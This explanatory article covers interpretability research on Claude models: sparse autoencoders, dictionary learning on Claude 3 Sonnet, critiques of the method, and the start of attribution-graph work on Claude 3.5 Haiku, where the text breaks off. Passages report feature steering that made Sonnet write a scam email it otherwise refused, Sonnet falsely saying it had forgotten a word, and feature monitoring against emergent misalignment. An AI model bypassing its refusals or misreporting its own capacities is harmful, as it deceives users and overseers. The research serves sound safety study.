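# What Anthropic's studies of Claude's internals confirmed and overturned from work on small models

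## What small models had shown, and what it takes to test it on a large one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its output, using the numbers inside the network as well as its behaviour. Researchers working on language models first studied toy networks of one or two layers, then open models with hundreds of millions of parameters, because these needed little computing power and every value could be inspected. The models that companies sell are far larger, and nobody knew how many of the findings from small models would hold in them.

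Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two relevant sets of studies. In 2024 its researchers applied a method called dictionary learning to Claude 3 Sonnet. In 2025 they used a second method, attribution graphs, to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes particular answers. Both were production models, meaning Anthropic sold or deployed them. Much of what the researchers reported has a precedent in small models, so the Claude results also test the earlier ones. Small models here are toy networks, or language models much smaller than the production models of their time, usually with public weights (the learned numbers that define a model).

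### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Interpretability researchers now commonly describe these layers the way Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) did in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads read from the vector at one token and write to the vector at another, so a pronoun late in a sentence can pick up something about the noun it stands for. The MLP layer, also called the feed-forward layer, then works on each vector separately, using simple units called neurons. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), these MLP layers contain about two thirds of a model's parameters.

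Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and the running total is the residual stream. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what attention adds and $f_i^l$ is what the MLP layer adds. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher score means a likelier next token.

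Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a late layer can read what any earlier layer wrote. But the stream has limited capacity. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that by the 25th layer of a 50-layer model, there are 100 times as many neurons upstream as there are dimensions to carry their output.

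### Why neurons are the wrong unit

Researchers can record every neuron in such a network at once and silence or stimulate any of them, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains. But most neurons don't have a single meaning, which makes it hard to study the network by finding the text that activates each one and writing down what the text has in common. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in a vision model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites earlier evidence that includes a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues, who found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

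The usual explanation for these "polysemantic" neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A 100-dimensional space has room for only 100 exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. If each concept gets its own direction and few concepts are present at once, the network can keep them apart. Some interference remains, because an active direction looks like faint activity in others.

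Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this does happen, in a network small enough to understand completely. They generated artificial inputs with known features and trained the network to squeeze them into fewer dimensions and recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero, which lets the network discard small amounts of interference. When the network had two dimensions for five features that were usually present, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the researchers made the features rare, it began storing extra ones in overlapping directions, which a version without the ReLU never did. The researchers said it was "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks.

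On this picture, the unit to look for is a direction rather than a neuron. In the Claude studies, a feature is a direction in a model's internal activity, found by a trained tool, that tends to respond to one recognisable concept. This definition is loose because nobody has a fully satisfactory one.

Researchers can find out what a feature does by observing it or by intervening on it, and intervention gives stronger evidence. To observe a feature, they collect the text on which it is active and check whether the supposed concept is there. This establishes a correlation, but Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that a sceptic can dismiss it because any system that learns to predict text will contain internal variables that correlate with what the text is about, whether or not it uses them as representations. To intervene,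 researchers set the feature to a chosen value in the running model, let the remaining layers finish, and compare the output with what the model produces otherwise. They call this steering or clamping, or ablation when the chosen value is zero. If removing a supposed Arabic feature makes the model worse at predicting Arabic and leaves its other predictions unchanged, the feature contributes to predicting Arabic.

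### The one-layer experiment

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied these ideas to about the simplest language model that nobody yet understood, a transformer with one layer, 512 MLP neurons and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. The Anthropic team had first tried to build networks without superposition, but gave up because training can favour neurons that respond to more than one context even when there is no superposition. For example, suppose a neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. The prediction error (cross-entropy) is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$ if the neuron responds to one context, but $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ if it responds to two.

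So they left the model unchanged and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activity. The autoencoder learns to rebuild that activity from a few active features at a time, and its full set of features is called the dictionary. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of MLP activity, and examined one with 4,096 features most closely.

The features documented in detail respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active. That share rises to 98% where the feature is strongly active and falls to 25% where its activity is weakest. No neuron responds to Arabic script as this feature does. A search of the 20 examples that most activated each neuron found only one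 Arabic example. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Pinning it at its maximum while the model continued the sequence 1, 2, 3 up to 10 pushed the output towards Arabic script.

Many of the stranger features respond to a common word in a particular setting. The feature for "the" in mathematical prose, for example, raises the probability of mathematical terms such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". One large dictionary had more than a hundred features that responded mainly to "the".

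The researchers had picked the four showcase features because a computer can easily recognise Arabic or DNA, so they needed another way to judge the typical feature. One researcher scored features and neurons without knowing which were which, using a 14-point scale that covered how consistent and specific his interpretation was and how confident he was in it. He sampled the whole range of activity, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated things can seem to respond to only one if you read only its strongest examples. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features. A version of Claude then wrote an explanation of each feature and neuron and used it to predict which tokens that feature or neuron would make more likely. Its predictions were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

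These are good numbers for a first attempt, but the human sample was small (162 features and neurons), the judge was an author, and the team set aside 460 of the 4,096 features as dead or almost never active. Two controls support the results. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained a dictionary on the result, the features either responded to single tokens or made little sense, so the structure doesn't come from the text alone. A second transformer with a different random starting point yielded similar features, with a median correlation of 0.72 between each feature and its closest match, against 0.46 for neurons. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, trained his own autoencoder on an open one-layer model and found that the core results seemed to replicate. However, more than half of his features fell into a cluster that he could not interpret,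 made up of very rarely active features that nearly all pointed the same way.

Replacing the real MLP activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues advise caution with both figures because they expect each further gain to need more and more features.

### Small open models, and the worry about scale

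The features of a one-layer model act almost directly on its output. This makes them easy to check but, as the Anthropic team conceded, also makes the results less likely to generalise to deeper networks. Parallel work on open models offered some reassurance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have roughly 70 and 410 million parameters.

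GPT-4 wrote a description of each feature from example text, GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the feature's activity on other text, and the feature's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. On average, the autoencoder features scored higher than individual dimensions, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions. The scores could still be modest: the first five features in one dictionary got 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost vanished by the last. The cause may be the autoencoders, or it may be the scoring, which ignored each feature's effect on the output even though late features are often easier to explain by that effect.

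The interventions were more persuasive. In one, Pythia-410M had to complete sentences like "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the answer is Bob. The researchers took feature values from a run on the same sentence with a different name and wrote them into the original run. They could shift the prediction by changing fewer features than principal components, one of the two statistical decompositions. In a separate test, ablating a single feature that responds to apostrophes mostly lowered the score of the "s" that often follows. But the dictionaries lost a good deal of information. When the reconstruction replaced one layer's activity, Pythia-70M's perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) rose from 25 to 40.

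*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which reports the test on Claude 3 Sonnet, recalls a major concern at the time that these results would not hold in a model people actually use. One reason was the compute required. Bricken and colleagues had calculated that an autoencoder with 100 features per neuron, on a single MLP layer 10,000 neurons wide, would have about 20 billion parameters. Rare features might also require a large share of the original training text, so training the autoencoder could take more compute than training the model it was meant to explain. The other reason was that large models might work differently from small ones, in which case more compute would not help.

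### What counts as a test

Dictionary learning is a method, and its success at scale is one thing to check. Five findings about what small models compute also have counterparts in the Claude studies:

- On questions that need two linked facts, small open models sometimes retrieve the intermediate fact internally without writing it out, though not reliably.
- In open models trained mostly on English, the middle layers appeared to lean towards English even when the prompt and the answer were in another language.
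- Experiments on small models found little sign that they prepare words well ahead of the one they are about to produce.
- Toy networks and small language models do arithmetic with circuits (groups of components that work together) that look little like the method taught in school.
- Small open models have features that separate names they hold facts about from names they don't, and these features affect whether the model answers or declines.

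A result on Claude confirms a small-model finding if the finding also holds in Claude, and extends it if the result adds new detail. The result revises the finding if the finding holds only in part or only below some size, and overturns it if the two contradict each other. The distinction between revising and overturning matters most for negative results. If small models lack an ability that Claude has, the result on Claude revises the finding rather than overturning it, because the original experiment was still right about the models it covered.

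The Claude models differ from the small models in size, though outsiders can't say by how much because Anthropic has not disclosed how large either Claude model is. Three other things also differ, so a disagreement between the results may not be due to size.

Besides size, the small models differed from Claude in post-training. The one-layer transformer and the Pythia models had learned only to predict text. Templeton and colleagues studied the finetuned Claude 3 Sonnet that customers were using, which had been trained further after that stage. A mechanism for declining a question might come from this later training rather than from scale.

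The dictionaries also differed between studies. Those for Claude 3 Sonnet had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features and decomposed the residual stream halfway through the model, whereas the one-layer study decomposed MLP activity. Dictionary size alone can change what researchers find. In the one-layer study, a dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64. A dictionary of 4,096 features for the same transformer had three: one mostly for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for. Features that together reproduce a stock phrase from software licences turned up only in the larger dictionaries. So a concept that appears in Claude's dictionary but not in a small model's may still be present in the small model.

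The last difference is the choice of prompts and examples. Cunningham and colleagues selected their features for the name-completion task by averaging over 50 sentences of one type, whereas an attribution graph describes a single prompt. Templeton and colleagues chose their first example features because they were straightforward to interpret, and say that these do not represent the whole dictionary. A hand-picked case can prove that a mechanism exists in Claude, which is enough to refute a claim that it doesn't, but it doesn't show how often Claude uses that mechanism.

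## Dictionary learning on Claude 3 Sonnet

On 21 May 2024, eight months after the one-layer experiment, Anthropic published its study of Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized model at the time, which it had released that March. Templeton and colleagues reissued the study as a paper in May 2026, but the experiments date from 2024.

### The autoencoder and its training

The autoencoder reads one vector $\mathbf{x}$ at a time from Sonnet's residual stream. Its first layer, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

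$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a learned pattern for feature $i$, and its dot product with $\mathbf{x}$ measures how much of that pattern the vector contains. The learned number $b_i$ can act as a threshold, so that the ReLU keeps the feature off unless enough of its pattern is present.

The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the vector from all $F$ features:

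$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

Each vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$. The decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the features' activity, plus a constant vector $\mathbf{c}$. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average of}\ \Big(\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\Big)$$

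The average is over all the training vectors. The first term is the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The second term, the L1 penalty, grows with the features' activity and so pushes most features to zero on any given token. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the team used 5. The penalty multiplies each feature's activity by the length of its direction. Without this factor, the autoencoder could halve the penalty by halving every activity and doubling the length of every direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

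The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of active features. Take a single feature whose direction has length 1 and whose true strength is $a$. If $f$ is the autoencoder's estimate of that strength, training minimises $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, and the minimum is at $f = a - \lambda/2$. Templeton and colleagues believe this "shrinkage" significantly hurts their autoencoders.

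Anthropic's researchers applied dictionary learning to the residual stream halfway through the model because they expected to find abstract features there. The residual stream also has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. They trained the dictionary on text that resembled Sonnet's pretraining data and contained no images or conversations in Sonnet's chat format.

The compute needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features times the number of training steps, so with fixed compute the team had to trade one against the other. They trained many smaller autoencoders and found that the lowest loss fell roughly as a power law, shrinking by a roughly constant factor each time compute grew by a given factor. The best number of features and the best number of steps also followed power laws, with the number of features rising somewhat faster. They used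 these curves to choose how long to train the largest dictionary. This answers part of the engineering worry, since the team could plan a large run from smaller ones. But the loss only measures reconstruction and sparsity, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that anyone can interpret the features.

The three finished dictionaries had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activity at that layer. The team called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live features, so the largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live features. Some of the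 "dead" features may be rare, since a feature for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would almost certainly be inactive throughout a sample that small.

### What the features respond to

Templeton and colleagues first examined four features with obvious interpretations: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. Unlike Arabic script, neuroscience is not something a simple program can recognise, so the researchers gave the checking to a larger model, Claude 3 Opus. For each feature they took roughly 1,000 places where it was active and had Opus score how well its description fitted the text:

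- 0: the description is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- 1: it is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the active words.
- 2: it is loosely related to the active words, or related to text near them.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the active words.

Opus rated the text highly consistent with a feature's description where the feature was strongly active. The ratings fell as activity weakened, much as the one-layer model's Arabic feature was less reliable when weakly active. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The weak activity may be how Sonnet represents a partial match, or it may come from interference between directions that aren't quite perpendicular, or from a fault in the autoencoder. The researchers were not too concerned, because strong activity influences the output most.

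The rubric can't detect the opposite failure, where the concept is present but the feature is inactive. The researchers found this harder to measure and did only a spot check. On the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, the Golden Gate feature was more active on average than any other.

A more demanding case is a feature the team found by giving Sonnet a short Python function with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt". The feature was active on the misspelling and on the same mistake in C and Scheme, two quite different programming languages. It was not active on "rihgt" in an English sentence about directions, so it isn't a general detector of typing errors. It also responded to division by zero, invalid inputs and attempts to add a string to an integer, so it isn't limited to typing errors in code. The researchers concluded that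 it represents a broad range of programming errors, though probably not all of them.

Another feature responds to what a function does. It is active on the name "bar" when the program defines "bar" as adding two numbers, and inactive when "bar" multiplies them. If "bar" only calls a second function, the feature's activity depends on whether that function adds. A list of tokens could not account for this, because the same name activates the feature in one program and not in another.

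Sonnet also accepts images, and many features respond to them even though the autoencoders were trained only on text. The Golden Gate feature is active on photographs of the bridge. A feature for backdoors in software is active on images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. The evidence is less rigorous than for text, because the researchers picked the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. When they used an image to search for features, they also had to filter out a set of features that were active on almost any image.

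The team randomly sampled 100 features and 100 MLP neurons to see what a typical feature is like. Opus explained each one based on some of its activity, then used the explanation to predict the rest. Features were significantly more interpretable than neurons on average. They also scored higher on the 0–3 rubric, and the researchers found them clearer in a separate sample of 50 features and 50 neurons.

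Most features in the smallest dictionary do not appear to match any single neuron. The residual stream collects the output of every earlier MLP layer, so a feature could simply reflect one neuron in those layers. The team tested this by comparing a random subset of the features with every such neuron. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

### What happens when researchers change them

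To steer Sonnet, the researchers split each residual stream vector into the part the autoencoder reconstructs and the part it misses. They set one feature to a chosen value in the reconstructed part, added the missed part back unchanged, and ran the later layers. Without adding it back, every intervention would also have removed the missed part, which could be up to 35% of the variance.

When the researchers set the Golden Gate feature to 10 times its maximum natural value, Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Raising the code-error feature to three times its maximum made Sonnet invent an error message for a program with no bugs. When they set the same feature to minus five times its maximum on a program with a bug, Sonnet gave the output the corrected program would have produced. When they also added an extra prompt symbol to the end of the input, Sonnet rewrote the code without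 the bug, although this result was sensitive to the exact wording of the prompt. When they raised the addition feature on a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

These interventions are strong evidence that the directions affect the output in the way their descriptions suggest. They are weaker evidence about how Sonnet normally operates, because the researchers usually had to set a feature outside its natural range to see an interesting effect. The researchers suspect this is because related features are normally active together, whereas an intervention changes only one. At around 100 times a feature's maximum activation, Sonnet tends to produce nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely.

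Templeton and colleagues also looked for features that bear on safety, and found many, including features for flattery, secrecy, scam emails, biological weapons and insecure code. Raising the scam-email feature made Sonnet write a fraudulent request for money that it would otherwise have refused to write. When a user asked Sonnet to forget a word, it replied that it had, though a transformer can't forget a word that is still in its input. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the reply, and when the researchers set it to twice its maximum value, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. Raising a feature for openness and honesty could also produce an accurate reply.

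The researchers warn against inferring much from the existence of such features. A model trained on many stories will represent betrayal whether or not it ever betrays anyone. They also say that many of these features could plausibly be useful for safety, but that they have not shown that any are.

A feature's activity turned out to be a poor guide to its importance, since the most active features on a prompt can barely affect the answer. In one test Sonnet had to complete "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", where "sad" is the expected word and "happy" the comparison. The researchers ablated each active feature in turn. The two with the largest effect were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness, which fits the inference a reader would make. They also tried a faster estimate called attribution. It takes the gradient of the difference between the two words' scores,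 computes its dot product with the feature's direction, and multiplies the result by the feature's activity. On this prompt and a longer one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, attribution had a correlation of about 0.8 with the measured effects of ablation, compared with about 0.12 for activity alone.

### What carried over, and what was new

The Sonnet results confirm the main finding of the one-layer study, that a sparse autoencoder finds directions that people can interpret more easily than neurons and that affect the output when researchers change them. The features also split as the dictionary grows, as the base64 feature did in the earlier study. The smallest Sonnet dictionary has one feature for San Francisco. The middle one has two more specific features in its place, and the largest has eleven. Related features lie close together. The features for Alcatraz and the Presidio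 are near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the one for Yosemite is further away, and the one for a French wine region is further still. Larger dictionaries also contain some new features, such as a group about earthquakes that has no counterpart in the same neighbourhood of the smallest dictionary.

The new finding is that some of Sonnet's features are abstract. They respond to a concept in any of several forms, so a single feature covers both insecure code and discussions about insecure code. The one-layer model's features mostly tracked scripts, formats and common words in particular settings. Sonnet's abstract features extend the small-model finding, but not all of its features are this general. Features for basic Python syntax partly carried over to Java, which is similar, but not to more distant languages such as Haskell. The code-error feature was the only concrete example the team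 had found of a feature that spans many programming languages.

Either Sonnet's size or its depth could explain why its features are so abstract. A one-layer transformer has no middle layer in which to build an abstract concept before predicting the next word, so even a very large one might lack such features.

### How large a dictionary needs to be

Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet in their largest dictionary, the researchers could find features for only about 60% of the boroughs. To see what determines whether a concept gets a feature, they took 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They gave Sonnet a phrase naming each concept and took the five most active features on the phrase's last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person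 judged whether any of the explanations described that concept specifically.

Whether a concept had its own feature was closely tied to how often its word occurred in the training text. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so a concept needed to occur roughly once in 12 million tokens to have that chance. For the smallest dictionary, it needed to occur about once in a million tokens.

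If the rule holds beyond the sizes the team tested, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to represent a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. That is about 85 times as many live features as the largest dictionary had. If 65% of features are dead, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion in total. The amount of training text would also have to grow in proportion to the number of features if each concept must appear a fixed number of times. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so under these assumptions it would rise by a factor of 85 × 85, or about 7,000.

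The rule comes from common nouns and proper names, and the researchers counted occurrences with a plain text search, which doesn't distinguish the metal "lead" from the verb. They also couldn't separate the influence of the autoencoder's training text from that of Sonnet's, because the two were so similar. Several features can also combine to represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City. Still, the borough result means that a missing feature doesn't prove Sonnet lacks the concept, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to certify that a model has no dangerous knowledge.

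Templeton and colleagues think Sonnet may have orders of magnitude more features than they found. They estimate that finding the rest, across all layers, would take much more compute than training Sonnet did, and say the field needs far more efficient algorithms.

More compute would not solve every problem. The researchers have no independent list of Sonnet's real features to compare a dictionary with, so they can't say how best to balance accuracy and sparsity. They also suspect that large models spread many features over several layers, which they call cross-layer superposition. Training on the residual stream helps because it sums the outputs of all earlier layers, but if later layers supply part of a feature, a dictionary trained at the midpoint can't describe that feature properly.

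### Random networks and random directions

Researchers have no ground truth for judging a dictionary, so they use indirect measures, which later work has found are easier to satisfy than people had assumed. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge which marked tokens had actually activated the feature. In many settings, the explanations scored similarly for trained and random networks. Scores dropped to near chance only in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it appeared.

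Text has structure of its own, and a random network doesn't destroy it. Suppose the input vectors are mixtures of a few active features, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is mostly zeros and the columns of $D$ are directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z}$, which has the same sparse $\mathbf{z}$ with new directions. An autoencoder may be able to recover $\mathbf{z}$, and the resulting features will look meaningful even though the network has learned nothing.

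The one-layer study included a random-weight control and passed it. Heap and colleagues also found a clear gap between trained and random-weight models among their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. The toy network's result is therefore weak evidence about Sonnet, for which Templeton and colleagues report no random-weight control. They compared 100 features with 100 neurons and found the features easier to explain, but this can't show that Sonnet learned those features.

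Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Features from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, which suggests more abstract features that the explanation scores had not captured. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that autoencoders fail on trained models. Since these are small models, the increase also suggests that abstraction comes partly from depth. The best evidence from Sonnet is also of abstract features. One feature responds to division by zero and to a misspelled variable but does not respond to the same misspelling in prose. It's hard to see how a random network would produce such a feature, and steering this one changed Sonnet's answers in the expected way.

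Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on synthetic data, where the true features are known. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four current autoencoder designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. In each case, the recovered features were almost exclusively the most common ones. The design used on Sonnet was not among the four, so these percentages don't carry over to it. Still, the results show that explaining a similar share of the variance, such as Sonnet's 65%, is little evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. The bias towards common features also fits what Templeton and colleagues found with chemical elements and cities.

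In a second test, on the open models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, Korznikov and colleagues held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. The most successful version kept every feature's direction close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. It scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal training. It also did about as well as normal training at editing one fact about a city without changing others (0.73 against 0.72).

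This result is less damaging than it sounds, because "close to random" overstates how random the directions were. In Gemma's space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, but a limit of 0.8 still lets a feature reach a similarity of about 0.6 with whatever direction training pushes it towards. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the explained variance in one comparison fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing scores fell less sharply. They describe their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

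### Different runs, different features

If a dictionary lists the concepts a model uses, training the dictionary twice should produce much the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting values. They matched the features of the two dictionaries as closely as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder patterns and its decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, and 42% between dictionaries of 32,000 features for Pythia-160M. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Some unshared features were easy to interpret, so they weren't all noise.

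Sonnet's dictionaries could be more or less stable than this. They used the older design with an L1 penalty, which Paulo and Belrose found to be more stable, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used this design with smaller dictionaries had reported over 90% overlap. But overlap shrinks as dictionaries grow, and the Sonnet dictionaries were up to 256 times the size of the one for Llama. Templeton and colleagues don't report comparing dictionaries trained from different starting points. The one-layer study did compare them, but its dictionaries were too small to show how stable Sonnet's are.

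Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, not the definitive list of its features. Most of what Templeton and colleagues claim is consistent with this. If steering a direction makes Sonnet ignore bugs, that direction affects Sonnet's behavior whether or not a second run of dictionary learning would have found it. But the dictionary can't be treated as an inventory. The number of features it contains for San Francisco, eleven, depends on the autoencoder as much as on Sonnet.

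### Simple baselines, and the method in 2026

Another criticism is that autoencoders don't help much with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested them on probing, which means training a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to detect a property of the text. They collected 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines, and simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data. The practitioner first had five standard methods, including logistic regression, and then also had probes built on autoencoder features. Under ordinary conditions, the practitioner chose the autoencoder probes on 14 datasets, and adding them slightly lowered average performance on the test data.

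The researchers had expected features to help most when data was poor, so they tried as few as two training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test text unlike the training text. The autoencoder probes had no consistent advantage in any of these conditions, and they often did worse than logistic regression on unfamiliar text. Neel Nanda, who had replicated the one-layer results, is a co-author.

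Templeton and colleagues had compared features with a simpler method of steering on seven concepts. For each concept, they computed a direction by subtracting Sonnet's activity on one or two examples without the concept from its activity on one or two examples with it. This direction worked about as well as the feature in two cases and failed in five. The result favours features, but the sample is tiny, the team tuned the strength by hand, and they acknowledged that simpler methods might match features if given more examples. The two studies don't contradict each other, because detecting a property and changing behaviour are different tasks, and Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out that autoencoders help with other tasks.

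Defenders of the method answer that probing tests the wrong thing, because the person building the probe already knows which concept to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues made this case in a 2025 paper titled "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts", which is cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). One example from the Sonnet study is the feature for inner conflict, which the researchers say they might not have predicted before they saw it active. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that features active on more than 10% of all tokens, or even more than half, reflect real properties of the model, although such frequent activity looks like a malfunction in a tool designed for sparsity. Its classification includes features that track position in the text.

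Researchers in 2026 still use sparse autoencoders, but often as one part of a larger procedure. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), for example, tries to prevent emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more broadly. It trains an autoencoder on one layer beforehand and keeps it fixed during the further training, so its features are a stable set of directions to monitor and penalise. The features have to be informative for this purpose, but they don't have to be the only correct ones.

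Researchers are still studying whether features are reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is subtitled "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility". Researchers also haven't yet agreed on a test for a good dictionary. Heap and colleagues want routine comparisons with randomised networks. Korznikov and colleagues propose their partly random autoencoders as a minimum standard, which a new design would have to beat clearly before its scores counted as evidence of real features.

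## How attribution graphs were built and checked on Claude 3.5 Haiku

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet show which features are active halfway through the model, and ablation shows which of them affect the answer. But neither shows how the features led to the answer. Suppose a model correctly names Michael Jordan's sport, and features for Jordan and for basketball are both active. The Jordan feature, the word "sport", or both may have activated the basketball feature. Ablating either feature could lower the score for "basketball" in all three cases.

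In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for building attribution graphs, diagrams that show which features influenced which others and the output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it mainly on 18L, an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. Because the team used the same tools on both models, a difference between them is less likely to come from the method. It could still come from post-training, since 18L had only been trained to predict text.

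### Replacing the MLP layers

Sparse autoencoder features at two different layers usually have an MLP layer between them. Because the MLP layer's output isn't proportional to its input, it's hard to say how much of a later feature's activity is due to a particular earlier feature. A transcoder gets around this by taking the MLP layer's input and predicting its output from a few active features, which then stand in for the layer's computation.

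Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activities of that layer's features are

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell})$$

The JumpReLU function sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The rebuilt output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is then

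$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

The features of layers 1, 2 and 3 all contribute to the reconstructed output of layer 3, and each feature has separate decoder weights for every layer it writes to. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, summed over layers, plus a penalty on active features. The penalty uses the tanh function, which levels off at 1, so once a feature is clearly active, further activation adds almost nothing to the penalty. This should shrink activations less than the L1 penalty used for Sonnet, which keeps growing as activations increase.

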